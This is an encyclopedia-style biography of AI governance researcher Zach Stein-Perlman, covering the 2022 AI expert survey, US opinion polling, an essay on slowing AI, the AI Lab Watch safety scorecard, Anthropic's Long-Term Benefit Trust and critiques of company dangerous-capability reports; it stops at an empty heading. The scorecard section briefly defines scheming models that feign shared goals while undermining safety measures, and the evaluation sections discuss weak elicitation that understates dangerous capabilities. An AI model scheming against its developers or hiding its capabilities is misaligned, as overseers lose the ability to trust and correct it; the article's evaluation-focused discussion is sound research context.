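# Zach Stein-Perlman: career, AI Lab Watch and later work

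## Education, AI Impacts and early writing on AI strategy, 2021 to 2023

Zach Stein-Perlman is a researcher in AI strategy and governance, the study of what companies, governments and funders should do as AI systems grow more powerful. Stein-Perlman joined AI Impacts, a small research group in Berkeley, California, in 2022 and had left by the end of January 2024. In April 2024 Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch, a website that scored AI companies on safety, and in 2025 added a second site, AI Safety Claims Analysis. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025 and now does "prioritization research for longtermist philanthropy".

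Frontier AI companies, which Stein-Perlman used to call "labs", train the most capable general AI models. Examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These companies run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could do serious harm, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack. A frontier safety policy is a company's published rules on which capabilities trigger which protections (Anthropic calls its own a Responsible Scaling Policy). Longtermism is the view that the welfare of people in the far future should weigh heavily in decisions now, and longtermist philanthropy is giving on that basis, here mostly to reduce the risk of catastrophe from AI. Much of the debate takes place on two public forums where Stein-Perlman has posted for years. LessWrong is about reasoning and AI. The EA Forum belongs to effective altruism, a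 movement of people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money.

### From college to AI Impacts

Apart from some backdated links to classic essays, Stein-Perlman's EA Forum posts begin in August and September 2021, with pieces on the governance of powerful AI and conflict between great powers. In a LessWrong comment from about that time, Stein-Perlman wrote "I'm currently an undergraduate".

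"Value Is Binary", a short piece from this period, helps to explain Stein-Perlman's later choice of work. Stein-Perlman argued that if the value of the future grows roughly in line with the resources a technologically mature civilization puts to good use, nearly all the probability falls on futures worth at least 99% of the best achievable one and futures worth between minus 1% and 1% of it. This is because a civilization optimizing for anything other than the good would produce almost no good as a by-product. Expected value is then close to the probability of a near-optimal future multiplied by its value, and since that value hardly varies among such futures, the way to increase expected value is to raise the probability. On this view, preventing catastrophe takes priority over improving a future that is already going fairly well. Stein-Perlman admitted that the case relies on "I struggle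 to imagine" as an argument. It also assumes that powerful parties with different values do not strike a bargain, since a bargain could produce a middling future.

Stein-Perlman dropped out of college to work on AI safety and later had second thoughts about recommending it. On 31 January 2024, in *Zach Stein-Perlman's Quick takes* (2023), a running thread on the EA Forum, Stein-Perlman announced the departure from AI Impacts, described the time there as a good experience, and warned others against leaving college "unless they have a great plan". Stein-Perlman wrote that even people who knew a candidate's work could reasonably worry about looking unserious if they hired someone without a degree, but cautioned that the evidence was a few personal experiences. The entry did not name the college. When a commenter asked about going back to Williams, Stein-Perlman did not correct the name and answered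 that there were probably better options than finishing the bachelor's degree.

AI Impacts tries to answer questions about the long-run effects of AI, such as when human-level systems will arrive and how much warning there will be, and publishes its findings as reference pages that its staff keep revising. Katja Grace co-founded it and led its research. In a year-end update, Stewart and Grace (2022) reported that the group had grown from two to seven full-time staff that year and had drawn more than 250 applicants. Stein-Perlman was one of three people hired as research analysts. According to the update, Stein-Perlman worked on the group's survey of AI researchers and a review of American public opinion. Projects then in progress included a review of AI forecasting methods and a study of what the Fermi paradox (the puzzle of why we see no other civilizations) implies about AI.

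### The 2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reached far more people than anything else from these years. The group emailed about 4,271 researchers who had published in 2021 at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. It received 738 responses, some partial, between 12 June and 3 August 2022, a response rate of 17%. Most questions repeated a 2016 survey word for word so that the answers would be comparable, and each person saw only a random subset of the questions.

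The central question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", or HLMI, which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to think about feasibility, leaving adoption aside, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Each gave three answers: either the chance of HLMI by three stated years, or the years by which the chance would reach three stated levels. The analysts fitted a gamma distribution, a standard curve for waiting times, to each person's answers and averaged the curves with equal weight:

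F(t) = (1/n) × [F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)]

Here Fᵢ(t) is person i's probability that HLMI arrives within t years. The headline forecast is the t at which the average curve, F(t), reaches 50%, which was 36.6 years, or 2059. A single date can hide wide disagreement. If half the respondents were certain HLMI would arrive within 20 years and the other half were certain it would take more than 100, the average curve would stay at 50% from year 20 to year 100.

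Respondents also divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes of HLMI for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median for "extremely bad" was 5%, the same as in 2016, and the mean was 14%. A quarter of respondents gave it 0%, while 48% gave it at least 10%. A journalist could accurately report either the low median or the large share who gave it at least 10%. Writers in *The New York Times*, *The Economist*, *Vox* and *Politico* cited the survey within a year, and AI Impacts (2023) also counted a segment on *NBC Nightly News*.

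Grace and Ben Weinstein-Raun ran the survey. Stein-Perlman analyzed the data with Weinstein-Raun and John Salvatier, and wrote the results page with Grace. Later citations slightly obscure these roles. For example, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites the survey with Stein-Perlman as first author, whereas AI Impacts' own suggested citation lists Grace first. Grace also wrote the EA Forum post announcing the results, though it appeared under Stein-Perlman's name.

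Five out of six people invited did not reply, and the missing answers could tilt the result in either direction. The 2026 review warns that such surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. But people already alarmed about AI might equally be more willing to spend fifteen minutes answering. The questionnaire's introduction partly addresses that concern, because AI Impacts described it as a study of "progress in artificial intelligence", which gave worried people no special reason to begin. It does not address bias from people who quit halfway. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) shows how far an audience can differ from the field. It put a similar extinction question to people who had chosen to attend an event at Harvard, and their mean answer was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% among AI researchers in 2023. The wording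 and date also differed, so self-selection may not explain the whole gap.

Wording is the more damaging problem because the size of its effect is known. The fullest evidence comes from the next edition of the survey, which questioned 2,778 researchers in the fall of 2023 and is reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024). Respondents asked to name a year for each probability put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those asked to name a probability for each year put it 34 years away. The gap was even larger between two questions about events that sound almost the same. The combined forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every *task*, but 2116 for machines being able to take over every *occupation*. The 2022 headline date left out the occupation answers and was therefore probably too early, according to that survey's results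 page.

AI Impacts' remedy was to assign the year and probability wordings at random and weight them equally. This keeps one arbitrary phrasing from deciding the answer, but it cannot establish which phrasing is better, and Grace and colleagues wrote that they do not know. Answers to the 2022 risk questions were also inconsistent. The median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI was 5%, but a different random group, asked about the same outcome resulting specifically from a failure to control AI, gave 10%, even though the narrower outcome cannot be more likely than the broader one. AI Impacts suggested that noise or the more vivid scenario in the second question might explain the difference.

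People who publish on machine learning may not know anything special about its dangers. Grace and colleagues largely concede this, noting that their respondents are experts in AI research who may lack forecasting skill or knowledge of the non-technical forces that will shape the outcome. They defend the answers as one piece of evidence among several, which seems right. The 5% is a weak measurement of the risk, but it seems useful as a record of what the field believes, which matters when people in the field say the risk is negligible or obvious.

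Changes between editions are easier to trust than any single date because the question wording stays fixed. The HLMI forecast moved by one year from 2016 to 2022, then by thirteen from 2022 to 2023, from 2060 (the earlier figure after small corrections) to 2047. In 2023, even the question wording that tends to produce later forecasts gave a shorter wait than the 2022 survey as a whole. The 2023 edition drew on six publication venues instead of two, which had no notable effect on opinion. Views on the worst outcomes shifted much less, and the median for extinction or permanent disempowerment was again 5%. Stein-Perlman is not an author of the 2023 paper, which cites Stein-Perlman's separate work on public opinion.

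### American public opinion

Stein-Perlman's work on public opinion began with a reference page, AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), which by January 2024 listed 45 surveys that Stein-Perlman judged high quality. One of the shorter posts on the findings, *The public supports regulating AI for safety* (Stein-Perlman, 2023), highlighted a Monmouth University poll in which 9% of Americans expected AI to do more good than harm, 41% expected more harm than good, and 55% favored a federal agency to regulate AI much as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines.

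By the time AI Impacts published *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023), Stein-Perlman had found about 28 surveys from that year alone. Its summary reports that concern is high, most people would rather slow AI than speed it up, and most support a pause on some AI development but not a ban. Fewer than 1% called AI the most important political issue, and people asked to compare threats worried more about nuclear war, climate change and pandemics than about AI.

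Support for regulation is broad in these surveys, but a politician who ignores it would seem to lose few votes, so it may not lead to legislation. The surveys also disagree on whether AI will do more good than harm. *US public opinion of AI policy and risk* (Elsey and Moss, 2023), which reports a poll for the think tank Rethink Priorities, estimated that 48% of Americans expected more good than harm and 31% the reverse, nearly the opposite of Monmouth's result three months earlier. The reference page notes that methods and questions vary. Agreement across many polls, as on caution and regulation, is therefore stronger evidence than any one percentage.

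### Whether and how to slow AI

At AI Impacts, Grace (2022) had already argued in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that people who fear catastrophic AI should at least consider trying to prevent anyone from building it. Stein-Perlman then asked which ways of slowing AI would make things safer. The short version of this work, *How to think about slowing AI*, appeared on 17 September 2023 as Stein-Perlman's contribution to an EA Forum debate week about pausing AI.

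The essay centers on "critical systems", meaning AI systems powerful enough to cause an existential catastrophe if their goals are wrong. Stein-Perlman judges any slowdown by its effect on four things: the time left before someone deploys such a system; the length of "crunch time", the period just before deployment when nearly critical systems exist; how careful the leading companies are; and how well they can coordinate instead of racing.

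Stein-Perlman considered crunch time especially valuable, expecting safety research to be most productive when researchers can work on nearly dangerous models. A company with more time can also more readily accept the "alignment tax", the extra resources and time needed to make a system safe. A slowdown can delay critical systems overall but shorten crunch time. Suppose critical systems are ten years away and the last two years are crunch time. If a two-year pause now led to faster progress later that cut one year from crunch time, the systems would arrive in year eleven, after only one year of crunch time. Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how much more valuable the crunch-time years are than earlier ones.

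Stein-Perlman's verdicts on seven scenarios follow from this.

| Way of slowing | Verdict | Main gain | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All dangerous AI slows uniformly, as if by magic | Great | More time overall and in crunch time | Negligible |
| One careful leading company slows now, alone | Bad | A slight delay | It falls behind and loses its influence |
| All leading companies slow together in crunch time | Great | Delay when time is worth most | None named |
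| All leading companies slow together now | Bad | Some delay | They use up the lead they would need later |
| Strong global treaty | Great | Stops unsafe development everywhere | If it collapses, faster progress among more companies |
| Strong US regulation | Good | Stops unsafe development in the US | The frontier may move beyond its reach |
| US moratorium now | Bad | A slight delay if short, a longer one if long | Rebound, and more and less careful rivals |

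Stein-Perlman's "strong" regulation or treaty mainly meant oversight of large training runs, through either a limit on computing power or tests during training that would halt the run if the model failed. Most AI, such as medical imaging or game-playing programs, would not need slowing.

Several of the unfavorable verdicts depend on the assumption that the companies then in the lead were safer than those that would replace them. The essay calls the leaders "luckily safety-conscious", naming Google DeepMind, OpenAI "and maybe Anthropic", but gives no evidence for this. Without that assumption, the case against slowing them is much weaker.

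In the comments, David Manheim objected that the scenarios describe end states but not who acts or how negotiations go, when in politics the process largely determines the result. Stein-Perlman agreed that end states are not enough but thought them a necessary first step because they reveal real disagreements. Another commenter argued that crunch time had begun with GPT-4, OpenAI's model of March 2023, and that a US moratorium could serve as the precedent for a treaty. Stein-Perlman granted that domestic policy can lead to international law, but did not think the period of unusually productive research had started. Others doubted that it would ever come. One asked what signs would mark its beginning, and the essay offers only the general answer that companies should be able to see it perhaps a year ahead, from "near-dangerous capabilities" in their models. This relies heavily on dangerous-capability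 evaluations, and on companies running them well and acting on the results.

### Toward the companies

Stein-Perlman had been shifting his focus to AI companies since spring 2023. "Ideas for AI labs: Reading list" appeared on the EA Forum on 24 April, a week after a similar list of policy ideas for governments. "AI labs' statements on governance" followed on 4 July, and a post on the companies' requests for outside input followed in August.

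Stein-Perlman's forum pages list original writing alongside posts that mainly share other people's documents, so a post listed there isn't necessarily Stein-Perlman's own work. Of twenty LessWrong posts by Stein-Perlman between May 2023 and April 2024, seven link to outside work, including Google DeepMind's papers on testing models for extreme risks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (its frontier safety policy) and an explanation of responsible scaling policies by the evaluation group ARC Evals. These links show that Stein-Perlman was reading more about what companies test for and what they promise, but they aren't evidence of Stein-Perlman's views.

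In its newsletter for April to June 2023, AI Impacts (2023) reported that Stein-Perlman was exploring "ways of evaluating AI labs for the safety of their practices". AI Lab Watch launched in April 2024 as a public version of that idea.

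## AI Lab Watch: scoring companies and checking their promises

Stein-Perlman launched AI Lab Watch on 30 April 2024 as a one-person project, "unincorporated, unfunded" and independent of any organization. The site listed actions that frontier AI companies could take to reduce extreme risks and scored several companies on what they were doing. In the launch post, Stein-Perlman asked for corrections, better criteria and an institutional home, and said feedback would help decide whether to keep spending most working time on the site or mostly drop it.

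AI Lab Watch was originally meant to attract attention. Stein-Perlman told a commenter on the EA Forum that by the launch this no longer looked likely, and that the main aim was to find out whether the project was worth continuing. Stein-Perlman thought a scorecard built for publicity would need criteria that more people could accept, a credible organization behind it and recognized experts to do the scoring, and expected someone else to produce one soon.

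### How the scorecard works

Each criterion describes something a company could do, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities. Stein-Perlman looked for public evidence that the company did it, scored the company on that criterion, and combined the criteria into category scores. The overall score is a weighted average:

overall score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w₇s₇

Here s is the company's score in a category and w is the category's weight. The weights add up to 100%. Stein-Perlman set them by how much each category currently matters for safety and how much the criteria reveal about that category. An important category that outsiders can barely observe may therefore have a low weight.

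The formula has seven terms because the 2025 version, which Stein-Perlman rebuilt from scratch, has seven categories. It also covers seven companies. On 13 July 2025 AI Lab Watch showed these scores, in percent:

| Category | Weight | Anthropic | DeepMind | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Microsoft | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 27 | 44 | 29 | 32 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scheming risk prevention | 21 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
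| Boosting safety research | 14 | 68 | 56 | 37 | 28 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Misuse prevention | 12 | 12 | 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Preparation for extreme security | 12 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sharing information on risks | 8 | 35 | 13 | 32 | 0 | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Planning | 6 | 14 | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **Overall** | 100 | 27 | 21 | 17 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

A scheming model pretends to share its developers' goals while working against safety measures to gain power. The security score depends on whether a company is preparing to protect its models from the world's most capable hacking institutions by the time AI greatly speeds up research. Both categories concern dangers that Stein-Perlman expected from more capable models, which helps explain why no company scored above 8% in either.

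Anthropic's overall score in the first version was 48%, after a correction. Because the criteria changed, the drop to 27% isn't evidence that the company's conduct got worse.

Readers can disagree quite a lot with the category weights and still rank Anthropic first. Weighting all seven categories equally gives Anthropic 26%, DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%, close to the published result. DeepMind leads if only scheming, security and planning are counted, again equally, with 13% against Anthropic's 7% and OpenAI's 1%. But those three categories carry 39% of the actual weight, and they would need about 73% for DeepMind to draw level with Anthropic, if the proportions within those three and within the other four stayed the same. The scores within the categories are more fragile, because a gap such as 8% against 3% may rest on a few judgments.

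Stein-Perlman said much the same on the site, "I endorse the words more than the numbers". Announcing the rebuilt version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* (2025), Stein-Perlman called it mainly a collection of information. When a reader asked why it then displayed so many numbers, Stein-Perlman replied that they conveyed real information and were much better than any existing substitute. One of the site's designers added that the numbers help readers find where companies differ most. Another commenter, Anders Lindström, asked what a score of 100% or 37% would mean. The designer's answer justifies the numbers as a guide to the text, but it doesn't answer Lindström's question, since no overall score corresponds to a particular level of risk.

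### Objections at the launch

The most detailed criticism of the first version came from Dan H, a LessWrong commenter who wrote on behalf of the Center for AI Safety about SB 1047, a California AI bill the center had co-sponsored. Dan H argued that the site promised to cover extreme risks but mostly scored companies on rogue AI (systems that escape human control) and gave too little weight to biological threats. Companies earned twice as many points for having someone work on scalable oversight (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors) as for red-teaming (trying to provoke dangerous behavior in tests). Dan H thought red-teaming was easier to assess and said the oversight work was effectively counted again in two other categories.

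Dan H also objected to giving points for voluntary pledges, which companies can easily break. Dan H found it implausible that Anthropic and OpenAI scored better on security than large technology companies, which have spent years protecting valuable systems. Overall, Dan H thought the scorecard was "a little too quirky" to put social pressure on companies.

Stein-Perlman thanked Dan H, mentioned some factual disagreements without listing them, and offered to consider a full rebuttal if readers wanted one. Stein-Perlman told another critic that Google's security was probably better, but that public information gave no objective way to show it. One suggestion was to check for basics such as physical security keys. The 2025 version instead scores preparation for future attacks, and puts DeepMind slightly ahead of Anthropic. It also makes the concern about rogue AI easier to see by giving scheming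 its own category, but keeps the emphasis on that concern, weighting scheming at 21% and misuse at 12%.

The first version gave points for checking who a model's users are. A company can't do this once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that define it, because anyone can then run the model. The criterion therefore penalized open release even when a model was too weak to be dangerous. One critic argued that a company with a good risk policy should be free to release weights when the benefits outweigh the risks. Stein-Perlman agreed that the criterion was flawed and suggested giving credit for being ready to add the checks once a model crossed a reasonable danger threshold, though this would not have changed any company's score. The critic objected that a company could then earn points by promising to add them. The 2025 misuse category took the conditional approach, giving credit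 for preparing safeguards for when a company's models could enable catastrophic harm.

Another commenter warned that the scorecard measured only relative responsibility, and that the company in first place could still cause a catastrophe. The low percentages on the 2025 site make readers less likely to assume the top company is safe than a simple ranking would. Later, a returning visitor complained that the site still gave no information about its author's credentials. The 2025 front page gives Stein-Perlman's name and mentions his worry about existential catastrophe, but lists no qualifications. The complaint was fair because the scorecard depends on one person's judgment, although readers could click on any cell to see the details behind a score.

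### Commitments and unanswered questions

AI Lab Watch also had a page, separate from the scorecard, listing AI companies' safety commitments. Stein-Perlman considered it the best of the site's reference pages. In the post announcing it, Stein-Perlman argued that companies should announce good practices as well as follow them, because an announcement makes a company more likely to persist and encourages others to copy it. Stein-Perlman added that if a step would be costly and ineffective for a company acting alone, the company should promise to take it once all its main rivals do, and explain what assurance of this it would accept.

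A commenter said the scorecard had overlooked OpenAI's "huge" commitment to give 20% of its computing power to its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI. Stein-Perlman pointed out that OpenAI had promised only 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. Because computing use was growing exponentially, that might be very little by 2027. Another commenter had heard OpenAI employees complain that the team had too much computing power, so the promise may have meant more in practice than its wording guaranteed.

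A list like this is most useful when companies change their promises. By the time Axios published *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* in July 2026, Stein-Perlman had not maintained the site for ten months.

Stein-Perlman also sent questions directly to several companies about a week before publishing them in a post, but failed to reach Microsoft. Stein-Perlman asked Meta what level of risk would make it stop releasing model weights, DeepMind whether Google could overrule it, and OpenAI what it planned for the cap on its investors' profits. One employee sent a limited personal reply that answered none of the questions. Stein-Perlman said the post was not meant to shame anyone and admitted not having tried hard to get answers, so the silence is weak evidence that companies had something to hide. After publication, Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic sent corrections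 and clarified some policies, and Stein-Perlman raised Anthropic's score from 45% to 48%. At that point no other company had offered substantive corrections.

### Could stockholders overrule Anthropic's trust?

Many of the questions to Anthropic concerned its governance. Anthropic had set up a Long-Term Benefit Trust to keep the company to its mission when that conflicts with profit. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes it as an independent body of five people who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a growing share, eventually a majority, of the board. Stein-Perlman thought people gave Anthropic far more credit for the trust than the public facts justified, and explained why in *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, published on 27 May 2024.

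Stein-Perlman's argument starts from Anthropic's statement that a large enough supermajority of stockholders can change the Trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the company's outside lawyers, presents this as a "failsafe" for stockholders. Nobody had published the size of the supermajority. If Amazon and Google held many of the shares, a few investors might be able to change the Trust, and the threat alone could deter the trustees from opposing them. The paper also says that some stockholders could "enforce" the Trust, but Stein-Perlman did not know what that meant. Anthropic also had not confirmed that the Trust had elected a director in fall 2023, as planned.

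Stein-Perlman inferred from the secrecy that the terms would probably look bad. This inference is the weakest step in the argument, because companies often keep legal documents private out of caution. Stein-Perlman's main request is justified without it, because Anthropic was using the Trust as a reason for people to trust the company and so should have published the terms that determine whether the Trust has power.

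Commenters disagreed about how much the documents would settle. Ozzie Gooen replied to Stein-Perlman on the EA Forum that few boards work well and that outsiders should expect little from this one until they see strong evidence. Another commenter doubted that Amazon and Google would invest billions in a company whose trustees or employees could pause its work for months. Others answered that investors might think a pause was unlikely or accept some chance of losing everything.

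Soon afterwards, Anthropic announced that the Trust had elected a director. One reader suspected that the company had timed the news to answer the post, but Stein-Perlman thought it was a coincidence or the result of internal pressure. Anthropic later put the names of its directors and trustees on a main page of its website, and by November 2024 the Trust was entitled to choose three of the five directors. Stein-Perlman welcomed these steps but was still worried about investors' power over the Trust, and was also concerned that the two AI safety experts among the trustees had left.

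Some details of the override have since come out. Longterm Wiki's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* reports that until November 2025 one way to change the Trust required 75% of a defined part of the voting power, while another depended on majorities of founders' and preferred stock. But in the LessWrong post *Anthropic's corporate structure*, loops (2026) noted on 7 October that the trust agreement was still private. The company's certificate of incorporation had no provision for stockholders to override the Trust, so loops concluded that any such mechanism must be in the agreement. Two weeks later Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, also reported that the Trust's rules were undisclosed.

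Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, states that the Trust elects a majority of the board. A company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains that Amazon and Google are among the holders of a class of stock that normally has no votes. This greatly weakens the 2024 worry that those two investors could take over the Trust.

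The Trust can still be outvoted, but by different people. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it, and that it looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. Its four trustees in October were a global health executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chair of the Federal Reserve and a physicist, with one seat vacant. The Trust elects most of the board, so "powerless" no longer describes it. But electing directors whom the founders accept does not show whether it could restrain the founders.

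### Did outsiders test models before release?

Three days before the post about the Trust, Stein-Perlman had also challenged the common belief that METR, an independent group that tests AI models, routinely examined new models before release. METR, formerly ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023. According to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* (2024), METR seemed to have had no special access since then.

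Stein-Perlman reviewed each company's disclosures and found only one recent case of a company giving an outside evaluator early access. Google DeepMind had apparently shared two Gemini models with the UK AI Safety Institute, a government body. The access was shallow because the models had already been trained to refuse harmful requests and the testers could not train them further. OpenAI appeared to give no such access, and in its Preparedness Framework it promised only that independent parties would audit its evaluations. The press reported that companies had agreed to give the UK institute early access, but Stein-Perlman suspected that no such commitment existed.

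Several companies used outside red-teamers, but Stein-Perlman argued that they were no substitute for evaluation groups. A red-teamer with expertise in biology, for example, might spend about ten hours trying to get dangerous help from a model. An evaluation group is skilled at elicitation, or getting a model to show the most it can do, and runs standardized tests that may have taken 10,000 hours to develop. Evaluators also need more access than ordinary users. If they can't get dangerous help from a model even after removing its safeguards, users are less likely to succeed. A thief who steals the weights can also remove the safeguards, so testing for that threat requires even deeper access.

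The post first left out the outside testing of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Stein-Perlman corrected it after Mary Phuong pointed out the error. No company seems to have replied publicly, but a commenter reported that, when asked, an employee of one company said outside evaluators were very slow and the company was far better at elicitation. If so, outside tests may add little to what the company knows, but they would still give the public evidence that does not depend on the company's word.

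Expense and engineering work were another possible obstacle. Anthropic had said that working with METR took significant engineering support, but Stein-Perlman couldn't see why ordinary API access would be difficult. In the thread about the questions to companies, one commenter said that fine-tuning access could be very expensive if a company had not built an efficient system for it. Another replied that a few thousand examples are often enough for an evaluation, and that this would cost little compared with the company's other work. Both commenters agreed that just letting outsiders query a model is cheap.

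By 2026 the debate had broadened from testing models to auditing companies. In January, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed outside assessments of companies' safety and security practices. Its co-authors include people from METR and Apollo Research. In October, Mowshowitz read Anthropic's filing as accepting "embedded evaluators", though the company wanted other measures to apply across the industry. Stein-Perlman's account of who had access is therefore best read as a record of May 2024. The questions it raised about how deep the access goes, and whether evaluators may publish, apply equally to evaluators working inside a company.

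### Other ratings and use by others

Stein-Perlman expected someone else to build a scorecard designed for publicity. The AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, closely resembles what he had in mind. Axios reports that seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories for the July 2026 edition. The institute also sent the companies a questionnaire, which five completed, a much better response than Stein-Perlman had received.

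The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* again puts Anthropic first, with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Anthropic leads in five categories and OpenAI in risk assessment, where Anthropic had led on AI Lab Watch a year earlier. Existential safety is the weakest category across the industry, which broadly matches Stein-Perlman's very low scores for scheming. The two ratings rely heavily on the same public documents, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it may seem.

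The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) ranked OpenAI second, ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch ranked DeepMind above OpenAI that same month. DeepMind owed its place on AI Lab Watch largely to safety research and planning, while the index also graded companies on current harms. The order below first place therefore seems to depend more on what the raters chose to measure.

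Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), of the nonprofit SaferAI, cite AI Lab Watch in a study that scores twelve companies' frontier safety policies on 65 weighted criteria. An EA newsletter writer who had been researching external evaluators found Stein-Perlman's post more useful than a *Politico* article based on months of interviews. These examples suggest that the site informed people who already followed AI safety. Evidence that it changed what companies did is harder to find, apart from the policy details that Hatfield-Dodds made public in response.

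## AI Safety Claims: do the test results show what companies say?

In spring 2025 Stein-Perlman launched a beta version of a second website, AI Safety Claims Analysis. The scorecard's risk-assessment category had reduced each company's testing to one percentage. On the new site, Stein-Perlman examined whether the test results in companies' reports supported the claim that the model was safe. Stein-Perlman intended the site mainly as a reference for AI safety professionals and knew of no other like it. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on 9 June, summarized the findings (Stein-Perlman, 2025).

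The reports are system cards or model cards, which companies publish alongside new models. To conclude from a score in one of them that a model is safe, a company needs a test of some skill that matters for causing harm. It also needs good elicitation, so that the score is close to the best the model can do. It should say in advance what score would be worrying, since a company that picks the threshold afterwards can always set it above the model's score. And it has to explain why a model below that threshold couldn't do serious harm. Nearly all of Stein-Perlman's criticisms concern one of these steps.

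Companies needed low scores to support their safety claims, but a model may score low only because of poor elicitation, meaning that the company's test failed to bring out a skill the model has. Poor elicitation can't produce a misleadingly high score, because a model must have the skill to score well.

### The 2025 reports

OpenAI concluded that o3, a model it released in April 2025, was below its "High" threshold in biology, but it didn't explain why or say what test result would have put the model above it. The company rates a model "High" if it could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats, and it said its models were "on the cusp" of this. It reported four tests of knowledge and troubleshooting. On one, o3 scored nearly as high as the test could measure, and on the others it matched or clearly beat human experts. OpenAI could have argued that answering questions like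 an expert is different from guiding a beginner through laboratory work, but it would have needed evidence for that.

OpenAI's reasoning about cyberattacks had a similar gap. The company said its models could not "sufficiently succeed" at professional-level hacking exercises, but Stein-Perlman pointed out that it never said how much success would be sufficient. Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for long research tasks, solved 70% of the exercises without internet access.

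Ten days after the June post, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, expected some successors of o3 to reach the High level. In July the company gave that rating to ChatGPT Agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, although it scored about the same as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests. The AI Agent Index's entry *ChatGPT Agent* quotes OpenAI as saying that the company lacked "definitive evidence" of such help to novices but had chosen "a precautionary approach". Caution was reasonable, but OpenAI seems to have based the rating on something other than the published scores.

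The main doubt about Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet concerned elicitation, or how well the tests drew out the model's abilities. Anthropic claimed to have shown that the model couldn't do software engineering tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Some of its evidence came from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which 100% very roughly matches expert performance. On part of RE-Bench, Anthropic measured 24% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21% for the earlier 3.6. METR had previously got 51% from 3.6 on the same part. If the figures are comparable, the score varied by 30 points depending on who tested 3.6, but by only 3 points between the two models when Anthropic tested both.

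Anthropic's and METR's scores may not be comparable. Anthropic said that differences in infrastructure prevented a direct comparison. Stein-Perlman suspected that Anthropic's elicitation was weaker, but admitted that METR's reporting was complicated and that his suspicion had not been investigated. The gap therefore doesn't prove that Anthropic underestimated its model by 30 points, but it is large enough that Anthropic should have discussed it, which was Stein-Perlman's main complaint.

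In its next report, Anthropic said Claude Opus 4 might have dangerous biological capabilities but Claude Sonnet 4 did not. It gave thresholds for many tests but mostly did not explain what they meant or which tests determined its conclusion, and Stein-Perlman called at least two of the thresholds absurd. Anthropic repeatedly noted that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, but a less capable model can still be dangerous. For one of its two key groups of hacking tests, Anthropic said only that Opus 4 generally did better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had already passed two of the three tests.

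Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 4 of the 12 hardest challenges in a new set of hacking tests. This apparently triggered the company's early warning that a revised model might reach the dangerous level within months. DeepMind published neither the score that triggers the warning nor the score it would consider dangerous. Stein-Perlman thought the tests were good but the elicitation was probably poor, because the model had no internet access and the report mentioned no other tools. When the site launched, Stein-Perlman wrote that better elicitation might well reveal dangerous skills. The June post instead called the scores low enough to suggest safety, and readers could defend either view because they had no threshold to compare the scores with.

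Meta provides the best evidence that elicitation matters, because other researchers repeated its work. Meta had concluded from low scores on its own hacking tests that language models were unlikely to disrupt cyberattack and defense. When the other researchers used basic techniques, letting the model reason step by step and use tools, its score on one set of tests rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepted that the model wasn't dangerous. But Meta had reached a true conclusion by an invalid argument, and could have cleared a dangerous model the same way. In the next version of the tests, Meta listed the missing techniques as a limitation but kept the same method. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted Meta among seven companies whose policies addressed elicitation, so having a written policy didn't guarantee good practice.

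xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had no dangerous-capability tests to criticize. It said it planned to run some eventually.

### One try or ten

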